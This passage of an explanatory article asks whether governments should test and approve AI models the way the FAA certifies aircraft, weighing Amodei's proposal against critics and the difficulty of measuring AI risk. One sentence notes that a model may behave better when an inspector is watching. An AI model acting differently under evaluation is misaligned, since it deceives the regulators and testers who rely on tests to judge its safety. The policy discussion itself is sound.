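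Countries can also protect themselves when a leading regulator makes a mistake. China grounded the MAX before the FAA did. European officials did their own review before letting the plane return in January 2021, and Chinese airlines resumed passenger flights on it only in January 2023. If one country approved an unsafe AI model, others would similarly benefit from having their own evaluators.

### Should governments test AI models like aircraft?

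In June 2026, Amodei proposed a system based on the FAA, in which officials could block the release of AI models that failed outside tests for four specific dangers. Either a government agency or private testers authorised and inspected by the government could run the tests, with protections against favouritism. Labs would also have to secure their models against theft and report incidents promptly.

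He acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need. He had learned from Anthropic's own safety policy that, under a fixed list of requirements, a company could put 95% of its compliance effort into things that turned out to matter very little and still miss some of the largest risks. He also thinks AI may soon resemble weapons-usable nuclear material more than aircraft, in which case his proposal would be too weak.

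Critics of official approval object for different reasons. In May 2025 Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government permission to release a model would be disastrous, though he has since come to support testing before release. David Sacks would rather rely on product liability. Others doubt that anyone can certify a general-purpose model at all. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that safety isn't a property of a model, because the same answer can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks for it and why. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has similarly argued that engineers assess a system for a defined use. The FAA approves an airliner for certain speeds, altitudes and weights, but people use an AI model for almost anything.

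This is a good argument against a general certificate of safety, but a weaker one against Amodei's narrower proposal. An evaluator can learn something useful by testing whether a model helps a novice make a dangerous virus, even without knowing who will eventually use the model.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that AI risk can't yet be measured the way aviation risk can. Aviation regulators can count failures per flight hour, and engineers can estimate how often a valve or sensor breaks. An AI model has no separate parts with known failure rates, and nobody knows what unit would replace the flight hour. A model, unlike a valve, may also behave better when an inspector is watching. The FAA's one-in-a-billion rule would therefore be meaningless for AI at present, although the agency's ban on relying on a single safeguard would still make sense.

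Timing is another difficulty. The FAA took about five years to certify the first 737 MAX, a modified version of an older aircraft, whereas a frontier model can lose its lead in months.

Congress first gave the government power to certify aircraft in 1926, when aviation engineering was still immature and flying was very dangerous. Manufacturers and airlines had asked for the law because they thought the public would not fly without it. The standards improved as investigators learned from crashes. Nick Reese, a former US homeland security official, suggested to Huamani and Chan that people should judge AI as they judge airlines, by whether flights arrive on time and without crashing. He added that "we do tolerate significant AI failures".

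Labs can learn from small failures in the same way if they report them. They can't rely on learning from accidents for the dangers that worry Amodei most, because even one accident could do unacceptable harm.

Aviation regulators also control aircraft before they are sold. A manufacturer needs an experimental certificate to fly a prototype, and the certificate usually restricts where the prototype can fly and who can be on board. The equivalent for AI would be requiring a lab to get permission to run an unreleased model internally, perhaps on the condition that the model runs on isolated computers and doesn't work on its successor. Amodei's November outline, which covers internal use, is closer to this than his June proposal.
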